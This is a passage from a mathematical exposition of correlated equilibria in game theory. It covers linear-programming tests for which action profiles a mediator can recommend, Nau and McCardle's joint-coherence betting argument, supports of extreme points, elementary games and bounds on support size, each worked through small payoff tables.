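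If the maximum is zero, the profile cannot occur in any correlated equilibrium. If it is positive, it is the highest probability the profile can have in a correlated equilibrium. Minimizing $\mu(d)$ instead gives the lowest probability, and since the set of correlated equilibria is convex, the mediator can achieve any probability between the two.

The ceiling of 1/3 for (3,3) in Aumann's game holds because $p_{TR}$ and $p_{BL}$ are each at least $p_{BR}$, and the four probabilities sum to 1, so $3p_{BR}$ is at most 1. Linear programming duality guarantees a similar proof for every ceiling, in which a weighted sum of the constraints rules out anything higher. Anyone can check a claimed ceiling without trusting the software by verifying a distribution that reaches it and the weights that rule out a higher value.

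Two profiles with the same payoffs can have different maximum probabilities in a correlated equilibrium. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, uses a version of the concert game in which meeting pays 2 to the friend whose favourite concert it is and 1 to the other. The friends miss each other if each goes to their own favourite concert or if each goes to the other's favourite. The first can happen with probability up to 1/2, but the second only up to 1/5, because a player sent to their less preferred concert obeys only if the friend is at least twice as likely to be there as not.

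The mediator usually cannot give several profiles their maximum probabilities at once. In Aumann's game, (0,0) and (3,3) can each have probability 1/3, but their total probability cannot exceed 1/2. However, averaging one maximizing distribution for each profile that can occur gives all of them positive probability. The support of this average is the maximal support of the game. A single linear program also finds the maximal support. It drops the condition that the probabilities sum to one, gives each profile $a$ a new variable $t(a)$ that is at most 1 and at most $\mu(a)$, and maximizes the sum of these variables. At the optimum, $t(a)$ is 1 if the profile can occur and 0 if it cannot.

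A very small maximum probability is easy to mistake for zero. In the traffic-light game, a crash can occur with probability up to 1/199. If each driver lost a million in a crash instead of 99, the maximum would be about one in two million, which a solver that rounds numbers might report as zero. A proof that an action profile can never be recommended shows that its maximum probability is exactly zero.

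### The bets that a choice implies

Nau and McCardle express that proof as a set of bets. Suppose player $i$ chooses action $j$ when $k$ was available. Whatever the player believes about the others, they must expect $j$ to do at least as well as $k$. They should therefore accept a small bet that pays

$$u_i(j,s_{-i})-u_i(k,s_{-i})$$

if they play $j$ and the others play $s_{-i}$, and that is void if they play anything else. At the crossing, a driver who gives way implicitly accepts a bet that pays them 1 if the other driver goes and costs them 1 if the other driver also gives way. (The payoffs here are amounts of money, and the players care only about their average.)

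Now let an outsider take the other side of these bets. She knows the payoff table but has no idea what the players will do. For every player and every pair of actions she chooses a multiplier $w_i(j,k)\ge 0$, which sets the size of the bet. Nau and McCardle imagine her leaving the multipliers in sealed envelopes, one for each action, and each player opening only the envelope for the action they have chosen. If the players choose the profile $s$, her total winnings are

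$$W(s)=\sum_i\sum_{k} w_i(s_i,k)\,\bigl[u_i(k,s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\bigr].$$

She has a riskless profit against $d$ if $W(s)\ge 0$ at every profile $s$ and $W(d)>0$. A profile $d$ is jointly coherent if no choice of multipliers gives her a riskless profit against it.

Nau and McCardle's simplest example shows why she has to deal with the players as a group.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
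| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Top always pays the row player 1 more than Bottom. Right pays the column player more than Left only if the row player chooses Bottom. The bettor sets a multiplier of 2 on the row player's choice of Bottom over Top and a multiplier of 1 on the column player's choice of Right over Left. She wins 2 at (Bottom, Left) and 1 at (Top, Right). At (Bottom, Right) she wins 2 from the row player and loses 1 to the column player, for a net gain of 1. At (Top, Left) no money changes hands. The mediator can therefore recommend only (Top, Left).

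The multipliers also describe a plan of deviations. If we scale them so that those leaving each action sum to at most one, $w_i(j,k)$ becomes the probability that player $i$ switches to $k$ after hearing $j$, and $W(s)$ is the sum of what the players gain by switching on their own. Viossat (2008), in *Properties and applications of dual reduction*, calls such a plan a dual vector if the summed gain is at least zero at every profile. A dual vector certifies that every profile with a strictly positive sum is impossible. (Dual vectors can also shrink a game, which a later section takes up.)

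Bets also explain positive ceilings. At the crossing, the bettor can sell for 1/3 a ticket that pays 1 if both drivers give way, and hedge by taking the bets described above with a multiplier of 1/3 for each driver. If both give way, she pays 1 on the ticket but collects 1/3 from each driver, and the price of the ticket covers the rest. If only one gives way, she owes that driver 1/3, which the price also covers. If neither does, she keeps the price. At a lower price she could not rule out a loss, because the drivers can follow a correlated equilibrium in which both give way a third of the time. Nau therefore interprets the floor and the ceiling as the buying and selling prices for a ticket on the outcome.

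### Why the bettor and the linear program always agree

Nau and McCardle's main theorem is that a profile is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. One direction follows from taking averages. In a correlated equilibrium, no switch from one action to another raises a player's average payoff, so the average of $W$ is at most zero, whatever the multipliers. If $W$ is also never negative, it must be zero at every profile with positive probability. A profile against which the bettor has a riskless profit therefore has probability zero in every correlated equilibrium.

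The other direction says that if no correlated equilibrium uses $d$, suitable multipliers exist. It rests on a separating lemma from linear algebra. For any matrix $A$ and vector $b$, exactly one of these two systems has a solution:

$$\text{(i)}\ \ Ax\le b,\ \ x\ge 0;\qquad\qquad \text{(ii)}\ \ \pi^{\mathsf T}A\ge 0,\ \ \pi^{\mathsf T}b<0,\ \ \pi\ge 0.$$

The vectors $b$ for which (i) has a solution form a closed cone. If $b$ lies outside the cone, a plane through the origin separates $b$ from the cone, and a vector perpendicular to that plane solves (ii).

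To apply the lemma, let $A$ have a row for each profile and a column for each bet, where each entry is the payment to the players from that bet at that profile. Let $b$ be $-1$ in the row for $d$ and zero elsewhere. If $x$ is the list of multipliers, then $Ax$ gives the players' total receipts at each profile, which equal $-W$. A solution of (i) therefore gives the bettor at least 1 at $d$ and at least zero at every other profile, and any riskless profit against $d$ can be scaled up to this form.

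If $d$ is jointly coherent, (i) has no solution, so (ii) has a solution $\pi$. The condition $\pi^{\mathsf T}A\ge 0$ means, column by column, that $\pi$ satisfies the incentive constraints. Since $\pi^{\mathsf T}b=-\pi(d)$, the condition $\pi^{\mathsf T}b<0$ means that $\pi(d)$ is positive. Dividing $\pi$ by the sum of its entries therefore gives a correlated equilibrium that gives $d$ positive probability.

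One set of multipliers can rule out every impossible profile. If one set gives the bettor a riskless profit against $d$ and another does so against $d'$, their sum does so against both. Viossat calls a dual vector that covers all the impossible profiles "strong". Given a strong dual vector and one correlated equilibrium that puts positive probability on every possible profile, anyone can verify the maximal support by arithmetic.

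### Some profile always survives

The bettor cannot have a riskless profit against every profile. Nau and McCardle prove this with the same idea as Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof: for any plan of switches, each player has a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities $p$ that the switches leave unchanged. With the multipliers scaled as before, this means that for every action $k$

$$\sum_{j\ne k}p_j\,w_i(j,k)\;=\;p_k\sum_{l\ne k}w_i(k,l).$$

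Suppose player $i$ draws an action from $p$. In the bettor's average winnings from this player, the payoff $u_i(k,s_{-i})$ has a plus sign in bets that compare another action with $k$, and a minus sign in bets that compare $k$ with another action. The total weights on the plus and minus terms are the two sides of the equation, so the terms cancel whatever the other players do. If every player draws independently in this way, the bettor's average winnings are zero.

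If she had a riskless profit against every profile, she could add up the multipliers and win a positive amount at every profile, so her average could not be zero. At least one profile is therefore jointly coherent. The independent draws in the argument need not be an equilibrium, since they depend on her multipliers.

### Reasonable choices that no mediator can recommend

A weaker test is whether each player could have a sensible reason for their own action. An action is justifiable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do. It is rationalizable if the belief involves only actions that are themselves justifiable by beliefs of the same kind, and so on. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) explains that rationalizability captures common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows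 that everyone knows it, and so on. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) argued that rationality alone cannot rule out any rationalizable strategy.

Nau and McCardle take a game from Bernheim to show how far apart the two tests can be.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

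Every action in this game is rationalizable. Middle and Centre are best replies to each other. The other four actions form a cycle in which Top is a best reply to Right, Right to Bottom, Bottom to Left, and Left to Top.

The bettor sets a multiplier of 1 on every comparison that starts from Top, Bottom, Left or Right, and places no bets on Middle or Centre. At (Top, Left) the row player has 0 and could have had 5 or 7, so she wins 12 from them. The column player has 7 and could have had 5 or 0, so she loses $2+7=9$ to them. Her net winnings are 3. The same calculation in every cell gives:

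| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only (Middle, Centre) survives, so it is the only outcome a mediator can implement and the only Nash equilibrium. The row player's multipliers move probability from Top and Bottom but never from Middle, so all of it ends up on Middle. The column player's multipliers likewise move all of it to Centre. The stationary distribution therefore puts all its probability on (Middle, Centre), so this cell had to survive.

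Suppose the mediator uses only the four corners. A row player told to play Top or Bottom can get 5 for certain by switching to Middle, so they obey only if they think they will win the 7 with probability at least 5/7. The column player needs the same probability. But exactly one of them wins in each corner, so under shared odds their chances of winning average one half, and they cannot both be willing to obey. Both would obey only if their beliefs conflicted, with each expecting to outguess the other.

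The certificate still holds if the payoffs are slightly wrong. Each edge cell of the winnings table combines one player's three payoffs with weights 1, 1 and $-2$, so changing every payoff by less than 1/4 cannot eliminate a win of 1. The corner cells tolerate larger changes, and the middle cell contains no bets, so its winnings stay at zero. The eight profiles are therefore impossible in every game whose payoffs differ from these by less than 1/4. When each payoff is known only to lie in an interval, Nau suggests replacing every payoff difference in the incentive constraints with its largest possible value. This loosens the constraints, so a profile whose maximum is still zero is impossible for any payoffs in the intervals.

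### Outcomes that no Nash equilibrium uses

The test can also show that a mediator can implement much more than the Nash equilibria. Nau and McCardle credit the following game to Aumann, who based it on earlier work by Moulin and Vial.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 6, 6 |
| **B** | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **C** | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| **D** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

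The only Nash equilibrium is (D, d), which gives each player a payoff of 7. If the players instead mixed evenly and independently, one over A, B and C and the other over a, b and c, each would get 0 a third of the time and average 5, so each would rather switch to D or d for a certain 6.

A mediator can help the players avoid the zero payoffs by putting probability 1/6 on each of the six cells with payoffs of 10 and 5 in some order. If the row player is told A, the column player has been told b or c with probability one half each. Obeying then gives the row player an average of 7.5, while switching to B gives 5, switching to C gives 2.5 and switching to D gives 6. By symmetry, the same comparison holds after B and C, and for the column player. Both players therefore obey, and each averages 7.5 instead of 7.

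All sixteen profiles are jointly coherent, including those with zero payoffs. If the mediator tosses a coin to choose between the six-cell distribution and (D, d), each player does strictly better by following any recommendation than by deviating. The mediator can then add a little probability to any profile without causing disobedience.

With three players, a mediator can get a player to choose with certainty an action that no Nash equilibrium uses. In a game that Nau and McCardle adapted from Aumann, the row player chooses Top or Bottom, the column player chooses Left or Right, and a third player chooses l, c or r. Payoffs are listed in the order row player, column player, third player.

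| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top, Left** | 0, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Top, Right** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Bottom, Left** | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **Bottom, Right** | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 0, 3 |

For the third player, c gives a payoff 2 higher than l at (Bottom, Right) and 1 lower everywhere else, so c is at least as good as l only if (Bottom, Right) has probability at least 1/3. Similarly, c is at least as good as r only if (Top, Left) has probability at least 1/3. If c is a best reply, the product of these two outcomes' probabilities must therefore be at least 1/9. But if the first two players randomize independently, choosing Top with probability $x$ and Left with probability $y$, the product is $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$, which is at most 1/16, so c is never a best reply. Without c, Bottom is always better than Top and Left is always better than Right, and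 every Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1.

A mediator can recommend c every time and toss a coin between (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right). Everyone obeys and gets 2. The coin can be biased, but neither pair can have a probability above 2/3, so 2/3 is the maximum probability of (Top, Left, c). The third player must not learn the result of the toss, because if they knew it was (Top, Left), they would switch to l for a payoff of 3. Nau and McCardle point out that the players could do this without a mediator. The third player announces c, and the other two agree in private on one of the pairs.

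This game also shows that the comparison with rationalizability depends on which beliefs we allow. If the third player must believe that the other two act independently, c is not rationalizable, although a mediator can recommend it. If the third player may believe that the other two players' actions are correlated, c is rationalizable. Under that definition, every action in a jointly coherent profile is rationalizable.

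### Should players care about joint coherence?

When a mediator announces its odds, the theorem needs no further justification because it identifies exactly which profiles can occur. Nau and McCardle go further and propose joint coherence as a standard of rational play for people who may have no mediator.

Nau and McCardle extend Bruno de Finetti's argument about individual beliefs to games. De Finetti showed that someone whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept a combination of bets that loses money for certain. His test starts from observable behaviour and derives probabilities from it. Aumann had assumed that players share a common prior. Nau and McCardle assume only that players should not let an outsider profit from them without risk, and derive that the players act as if they had a common prior. The players also need not agree on a particular correlated equilibrium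 or put exact numbers on their beliefs, because any arrangement that leads to a jointly coherent profile is enough.

Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, also reject the independence that Nash equilibrium requires. They argue that people who know the rules of the game, and know that the others are rational, have usually had some chance to talk. Even without any coordination, the players' choices may look correlated to an observer, for example when the players intend to play one of several Nash equilibria but have not revealed which.

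An obvious objection is that the betting market usually does not exist. They reply that game theory already assumes that players know each other's payoffs and probabilities precisely, and know that they know. If the players cannot imagine a market in which they would bet on those numbers, that assumption is doubtful too. This is a fair answer to a conventional game theorist, but it gives someone who doubts both assumptions no reason to accept the standard.

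The step from the individual to the group is harder to defend. Suppose that in Bernheim's game the row player plays Top because they expect Right, and the column player plays Right because they expect Bottom. Each expects to win 9 from the bettor, but one will win 9 and the other will lose 12. The group is certain to lose 3 to the bettor, yet neither player breaks any rule of individual rationality or has a reason of their own to stop. Asking them to avoid the loss amounts to asking them not to hold conflicting beliefs, which is very close to assuming a common prior.

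Critics of the common prior therefore have reason to resist joint coherence too. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, argues that Bayesian decision theory doesn't require people to start from the same probabilities, especially about social events, where the right belief depends on what everyone else believes. Hédoin reports Aumann's defence that people with the same information should hold the same probabilities, but replies that this merely restates the assumption, and gives sports betting as a case where people with the same information disagree. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*, argues that a common prior is incompatible with players choosing their strategies independently. These criticisms have little force when a mediator supplies the shared probabilities and correlates the players' choices, but they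 count against using the test to predict what people will do without one.

Risk aversion also complicates the bets, because the same sum of money can be worth more to a player who has lost than to one who has won. Nau gives the example of matching pennies between players for whom an extra dollar is worth twice as much after a loss as after a win. In terms of utility, the game still has one correlated equilibrium, with probability 1/4 on each cell. But the money bets that these players would accept are consistent with a tetrahedron of distributions, in which any one cell can have probability up to 8/15. These probabilities reflect both the players' beliefs and how much they value money in each outcome, so they are not the probabilities that a mediator could use. The linear program avoids this problem if the payoffs in the table are utilities.

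## Working out every possible support from the extreme points

The test in the previous section checks one action profile at a time, but a mediator often needs to know which profiles can occur together. For example, if both drivers sometimes give way, must each of them also sometimes go through alone? We can answer all such questions from the extreme points, because the support of a mixture depends only on which extreme points have positive weight, not on how large those weights are.

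### Supports are unions

A set of action profiles is the support of some correlated equilibrium exactly when it is a union of supports of extreme points.

To prove this, take any correlated equilibrium $\mu$ and write it as a mixture of extreme points $v_1,\dots,v_k$ with positive weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$. The probability of a profile $a$ is then

$$\mu(a)=w_1v_1(a)+\dots+w_kv_k(a).$$

None of these terms is negative, so the sum is positive exactly when at least one of the extreme points gives $a$ positive probability. The support of $\mu$ is therefore the union of their supports. Conversely, the equal-weight average of any collection of extreme points is a correlated equilibrium because the set of correlated equilibria is convex, and by the same reasoning its support is the union of their supports.

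The union of the supports of all the extreme points is the maximal support, and every point in the relative interior of the polytope has this support. The relative interior is the polytope without its boundary, where the boundary is taken within the smallest flat space containing the polytope. For example, the relative interior of a triangle in three-dimensional space is the triangle without its edges. Suppose $\mu$ is in the relative interior and another correlated equilibrium $\nu$ uses profile $a$. The line segment from $\nu$ to $\mu$ can be extended slightly past $\mu$ to a point $\nu'$ that is still in the polytope. So $\mu$ is a mixture of $\nu$ and $\nu'$ with positive weight on $\nu$, and hence $\mu(a)>0$.

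The converse fails. The coin-tossing equilibrium of Aumann's game uses all four profiles, but it is a corner of the polytope.

### The six supports in Aumann's game

Four profiles have fifteen non-empty subsets, and six of them can be supports:

| Support | Extreme points that produce it | Faces with this support |
|---|---|---|
| (4,1) | row player drives on | 1 |
| (1,4) | column player drives on | 1 |
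| (4,1), (1,4) | both pure equilibria | 1 |
| (4,1), (1,4), (3,3) | no collision | 4 |
| (0,0), (4,1), (1,4) | never both yielding | 4 |
| all four | independent coin tosses | 10 |

The last column counts the double pyramid's 21 faces, which are its vertices, edges, sides and the solid itself. Every correlated equilibrium lies in the relative interior of exactly one face, and all points in that interior have the same support, by the same argument as for the whole polytope. A game therefore can't have more supports than its polytope has faces, and this game has far fewer.

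The nine missing sets all break the rule that (3,3) and (0,0) can each occur only if (4,1) and (1,4) both occur. So a mediator that sometimes tells both drivers to give way must also sometimes send the row player through alone and sometimes the column player. If it used only (3,3) and (4,1), the column player would always give way, so a row player told to give way would drive on.

The five extreme points form 31 non-empty collections, but their supports have only six different unions. The coin-tossing equilibrium adds no new support, because the no-collision and never-both-yielding points together already cover all four profiles. But Rudov and colleagues note that it is the only correlated equilibrium that maximizes the total probability of (0,0) and (3,3). That total is 1/2, whereas mixtures of the other four extreme points never exceed 1/3.

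The extreme points of the traffic-light game of Brandenburg and colleagues have the same five supports, so the full list of possible supports is also the same, although both drivers stop 98% of the time in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. More generally, a two-by-two game in which none of the four payoff differences is zero has either one possible support or six. If it has six, they are arranged as in the table, up to relabelling.

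In larger games, the quickest way to list the possible supports is to take the extreme points one at a time. We start with an empty list. For each extreme point, we add its support and the union of that support with each set already on the list, then delete duplicates.

The outcomes shared by two workable plans may not form a workable plan. In the number-picking game of Stein and colleagues, the opponent's number must average zero after every recommendation. In one equilibrium, each player tosses a coin between 1 and −1, which uses four cells. The closed path shown earlier uses eight, and three cells appear in both. If a plan used only those three, a row player told 1 would always face an opponent told 1, so the opponent's average would be 1 and the row player would switch to a negative number.

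### Banning some outcomes

A mediator may have to guarantee that some profiles, such as a collision, never occur. The total probability of the banned profiles is at least zero in every correlated equilibrium, and the ban requires it to equal zero. The equilibria that respect the ban, if any exist, therefore form a face of the polytope.

The extreme points of this face are also extreme points of the whole polytope. If an extreme point $v$ of the face is a mixture of two correlated equilibria, neither can give a banned profile positive probability, since $v$ would then do so too. So both lie in the face, and because $v$ is extreme there, both equal $v$.

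This means that a ban needs no new calculation if the list of extreme points is at hand. Cross out every extreme point that uses a banned profile, and the equilibria that respect the ban are the mixtures of those that remain. If none remains, the ban is impossible. In Aumann's game:

- Banning (0,0) leaves the two pure equilibria and the no-collision point. The ban costs nothing in total payoff, since the no-collision point has the highest total.
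- Banning (3,3) leaves the two pure equilibria and the never-both-yielding point, and lowers the best total to 5.
- Banning (4,1) leaves only the pure equilibrium (1,4), so it also rules out (0,0) and (3,3).
- Banning both (4,1) and (1,4) leaves nothing.

Crossing corners off the list works only when the limit is zero. If (3,3) must have a probability of at least 10%, the limit cuts through the solid and creates corners that were not on the list. One of them puts 80% on (4,1) and 10% on each of (1,4) and (3,3).

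If a mediator must make a profile occur sometimes, but not with any particular frequency, it can do so with little change to its original plan. It can keep 99% weight on that plan and put the other 1% on an extreme point that uses the profile.

Never recommending an action is also different from removing it from the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, no correlated equilibrium avoids the action that is always better, but if nobody could take that action, the players would have to cooperate. Even actions that no correlated equilibrium uses can matter. Viossat, in *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria*, gives this example:

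| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A column player told to play Right would switch to Left if there were any chance of Bottom, so (Bottom, Right) has probability zero. A row player told to play Bottom would then be sure of facing Left and would switch to Top, so no mediator can recommend Bottom. The row player can still switch to Bottom when told to play Top, so they obey only if Left is at least as likely as Right. The possible supports are therefore (Top, Left) alone, and (Top, Left) with (Top, Right).

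If we delete Bottom because nobody plays it, the row player has no choice left and the column player gets 1 from either action. Every distribution over the two remaining cells is then an equilibrium, including (Top, Right) with certainty, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. When we ban a profile, we should therefore set its probability to zero but keep every incentive constraint, including those about switching to actions the mediator never recommends.

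Some equilibria do not depend on such ties. Viossat proved in his work on dual reduction that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in which a player would do strictly worse by switching to any action that no mediator can recommend. In this game, that equilibrium is (Top, Left), where switching to Bottom would give the row player 0 instead of 1.

### Finding the maximal support without the list

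When there are too many extreme points to list, a mediator can find the maximal support by running the membership test on every profile, or by solving the single linear program from the previous section. That program applies a general method from *Identifying the set of always-active constraints in a system of linear inequalities* (Freund, Roundy and Todd, 1985), which uses one linear program to find all the constraints that hold with equality at every solution.

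It works because the entries of a solution need not sum to one, so we can scale up an equilibrium with maximal support until every positive entry is at least 1. Then $t(a)$ reaches 1 for every possible profile at once.

The same method works for the incentive constraints. We give each constraint a variable that is at most 1 and at most the amount by which the constraint holds, and add these variables to the sum being maximized. In the solution, a variable equals 1 if its constraint can hold strictly and 0 if the constraint is tight in every correlated equilibrium. Dividing the outcome weights by their total gives a point in the relative interior. In Aumann's game, one solution gives the weights 1, 2, 2 and 1 to (0,0), (4,1), (1,4) and (3,3). All four incentive constraints then hold by 1, and dividing the weights by 6 gives the probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

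We can check whether a set $S$ can be a support by fixing the probability of every profile outside $S$ at zero and rerunning the program for the maximal support. This gives the largest support contained in $S$, so $S$ is a support exactly when the result is all of $S$. For the set consisting of (4,1) and (3,3), the program returns only (4,1), so this set is not a support.

### Possible actions that cannot meet

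It may seem enough to find the actions that each player can be told to take and then to combine them freely. But the maximal support need not contain every combination. In the following game the column player always gets 0:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Top is as good as Bottom against Left and worse against Right, so a row player told Top obeys only if they are certain that the column player was told Left. The only restriction is that (Top, Right) has probability zero, so the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the other three cells.

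This example depends on a tie. If the row player's payoff at (Top, Left) were 1.01, (Top, Right) could occur with at most 1% of the probability of (Top, Left). With a payoff of 0.99, Top could not occur at all. In both cases the maximal support would consist of every combination of the actions that can occur. When there are exact ties, the only safe procedure is to test each profile rather than each action.

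### Different extreme points with the same support

The support also does not determine the probabilities, even at an extreme point. Here too the column player always gets 0:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | −2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | −2, 0 |

Suppose the mediator always recommends Top to the row player and recommends Left to the column player with probability $p$. Switching to Middle would give the row player $-2p+(1-p)=1-3p$, and switching to Bottom would give $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$. The row player obeys if neither is positive, that is, if $p$ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

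These equilibria form a face of the polytope because they give probability zero to every cell in the Middle and Bottom rows. The face is a line segment, and its two ends, $p=1/3$ and $p=2/3$, are extreme points of the whole polytope. Both have (Top, Left) and (Top, Right) as their support, but different constraints are tight. At $p=1/3$ the row player is indifferent between Top and Middle, and at $p=2/3$ between Top and Bottom. Knowing the support is therefore not enough to choose the probabilities. For example, if the mediator recommended Left 80% of the time, the row player would switch to Bottom.

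The six extreme points of the whole polytope have five different supports. After Middle, Right must be at least twice as likely as Left, so the mediator can use both Middle cells, only (Middle, Right), or neither. The condition is reversed after Bottom, which allows both Bottom cells, only (Bottom, Left), or neither. The two Top cells must appear together or not at all. Excluding the empty set, this gives $2\times3\times3-1=17$ possible supports out of 63 non-empty sets of cells.

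In some games the support does identify an extreme point. Viossat calls a game tight if every incentive constraint holds with equality in every correlated equilibrium, as in the number-picking game. Suppose $v$ and $w$ are extreme points of a tight game and $w$ uses every profile that $v$ uses. Subtracting a small enough multiple of $v$ from $w$ leaves a non-negative vector that still satisfies every constraint with equality. Rescaled to sum to one, this vector is a correlated equilibrium, and $w$ is a mixture of it and $v$. Since $w$ is extreme, it must equal $v$. The extreme points of a tight game are therefore exactly the equilibria whose supports contain no smaller equilibrium support. The argument breaks down in other games because the difference of two vectors that satisfy an inequality may violate it.

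### Elementary games, where every profile is possible

A game is elementary if it has a correlated equilibrium that satisfies every incentive constraint strictly. Such an equilibrium must recommend every action with positive probability, since the constraints for an action it never recommends reduce to $0\ge0$ and cannot hold strictly. Roger Myerson introduced these games in 1997.

Every profile of an elementary game is possible. If all the constraints hold with something to spare, the mediator can mix in a little of any distribution whatever, even one that nobody would obey on its own, and the constraints still hold. To see how much it can mix in, let $\delta$ be the smallest amount by which any constraint holds, and let $M$ be the most that any player could gain at any profile by switching actions. With weight $\varepsilon$ on the arbitrary distribution, every constraint holds with at least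 $(1-\varepsilon)\delta-\varepsilon M$ to spare. This is not negative as long as

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\delta}{\delta+M}.$$

In Aumann's game, a fair coin toss between (4,1) and (1,4) satisfies all four constraints with 1/2 to spare, and neither player can gain more than 1 by switching. The mediator can therefore toss the coin two thirds of the time and choose outcomes in any way in the remaining third. Always choosing (3,3) in that third gives the no-collision point.

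Every set of profiles that contains the support of the strict equilibrium is also a support, because the mediator can choose which profiles to mix in. The coin toss uses two cells, and adding neither, either or both of the other two cells gives four of the six supports in the catalogue. The remaining two are the supports of the pure equilibria. In the sixteen-cell game that Nau and McCardle credit to Aumann, the strict equilibrium described earlier uses seven cells. This leaves nine to include or omit, so there are at least $2^9=512$ supports.

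Myerson (2025) points out in *Dual Reduction of Bayesian Games* that almost all correlated equilibria of an elementary game satisfy every incentive constraint strictly, because mixing a little of one strict equilibrium into any other equilibrium produces a strict one.

A game can fail to be elementary even though every profile is possible. Viossat (2003), in *Elementary Games and Games Whose Correlated Equilibrium Polytope Has Full Dimension*, shows that a game is elementary exactly when its polytope has full dimension and no player has two actions that always give that player the same payoff. One of his examples has full support but not full dimension:

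| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, −2 |

The row player wants to be on the diagonal and the column player wants to avoid it. The only correlated equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium, with probabilities 2/9 and 4/9 in the top row and 1/9 and 2/9 in the bottom row. The only possible support is therefore the set of all four profiles.

The maximal support can therefore stay the same while the catalogue behind it collapses. Myerson takes a three-by-three game from Lloyd Shapley and varies the payoff $k$ on the diagonal:

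| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $k,k$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | $k,k$ | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | $k,k$ |

Suppose the mediator puts probability 1/6 on each of the six cells off the diagonal. A row player told Top expects 1/2 from obeying, $(k+1)/2$ from switching to Middle and $k/2$ from switching to Bottom. If $k$ is negative, obeying is strictly best after this and every other recommendation. The game is therefore elementary, and the mediator can implement a support made up of the six off-diagonal cells and any subset of the diagonal cells, including none. If $k$ is between 0 and 1, the only correlated equilibrium has both players independently choosing each of their three actions with probability 1/3, so the mediator has to put probability 1/9 on each of the nine cells.

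The maximal support contains all nine profiles at both $k = -0.01$ and $k = 0.01$, but at $k = 0.01$ it is the only support the mediator can implement. The six-cell plan fails there because a player told Top would gain by switching, though only 0.005.

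## How many action profiles a correlated equilibrium has to use

The number of action profiles a mediator needs depends on the number of incentive constraints, which grows much more slowly with the number of players than the total number of profiles does. That total grows exponentially, so large groups would be very hard to coordinate if the mediator always had to use every profile, as in Shapley's game with $k=0.01$.

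### A limit on the support of an extreme point

Suppose an extreme point uses $s$ profiles. By the uniqueness test, its tight constraints, read as equations, have only one solution that sums to one. The profiles with probability zero drop out, which leaves $s$ unknowns. The remaining equations are the tight incentive constraints and the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Linear equations can have a unique solution only if there are at least as many equations as unknowns, so

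$$s\ \le\ 1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i(m_i-1).$$

Rudov and colleagues take this bound from Winkler's *Extreme Points of Moment Sets* (1988), which covers any set of probability distributions defined by finitely many conditions on averages, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. Pinelis's *On the extreme points of moments sets* (2012) proves for very general spaces that an extreme point under $k$ such conditions needs at most $k$ outcomes. The bound does not apply to the number-picking game of Stein and colleagues when choices are continuous, because the game then has infinitely many incentive constraints.

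| Players | Actions each | Action profiles | Bound on the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 181 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 19 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 21 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 41 |

When each of the $n$ players has two actions, the bound is $2n+1$ out of $2^n$ profiles. For ten players the bound is 21. A Nash equilibrium in which all ten randomize uses all 1,024 profiles, so it cannot be an extreme point.

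For two players the bound is useless. If they have $m_1$ and $m_2$ actions, it exceeds the total number of profiles by

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(m_1-m_2)^2+(m_1-1)^2+(m_2-1)^2\bigr],$$

which is never negative. It can also fail with three players if one of them has many more actions than the others. With four, two and two actions, the bound is 17 and the game has 16 profiles.

If the mediator wants to give the players particular expected payoffs, the bound on the number of profiles rises by $n$, because fixing the payoffs of $n$ players adds $n$ equations. With ten players and two actions each, the mediator needs at most 31 profiles to achieve any expected payoffs that are possible in a correlated equilibrium.

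### Shortening an existing plan

Germano and Lugosi (2006), in *Existence of sparsely supported correlated equilibria*, prove that every game has a correlated equilibrium that leaves out at least

$$\prod_i m_i-1-\sum_i m_i(m_i-1)$$

profiles. For ten players with two actions each, this is 1,003. The bound for extreme points gives the same number, but their proof is also a procedure for shortening any plan the mediator already has.

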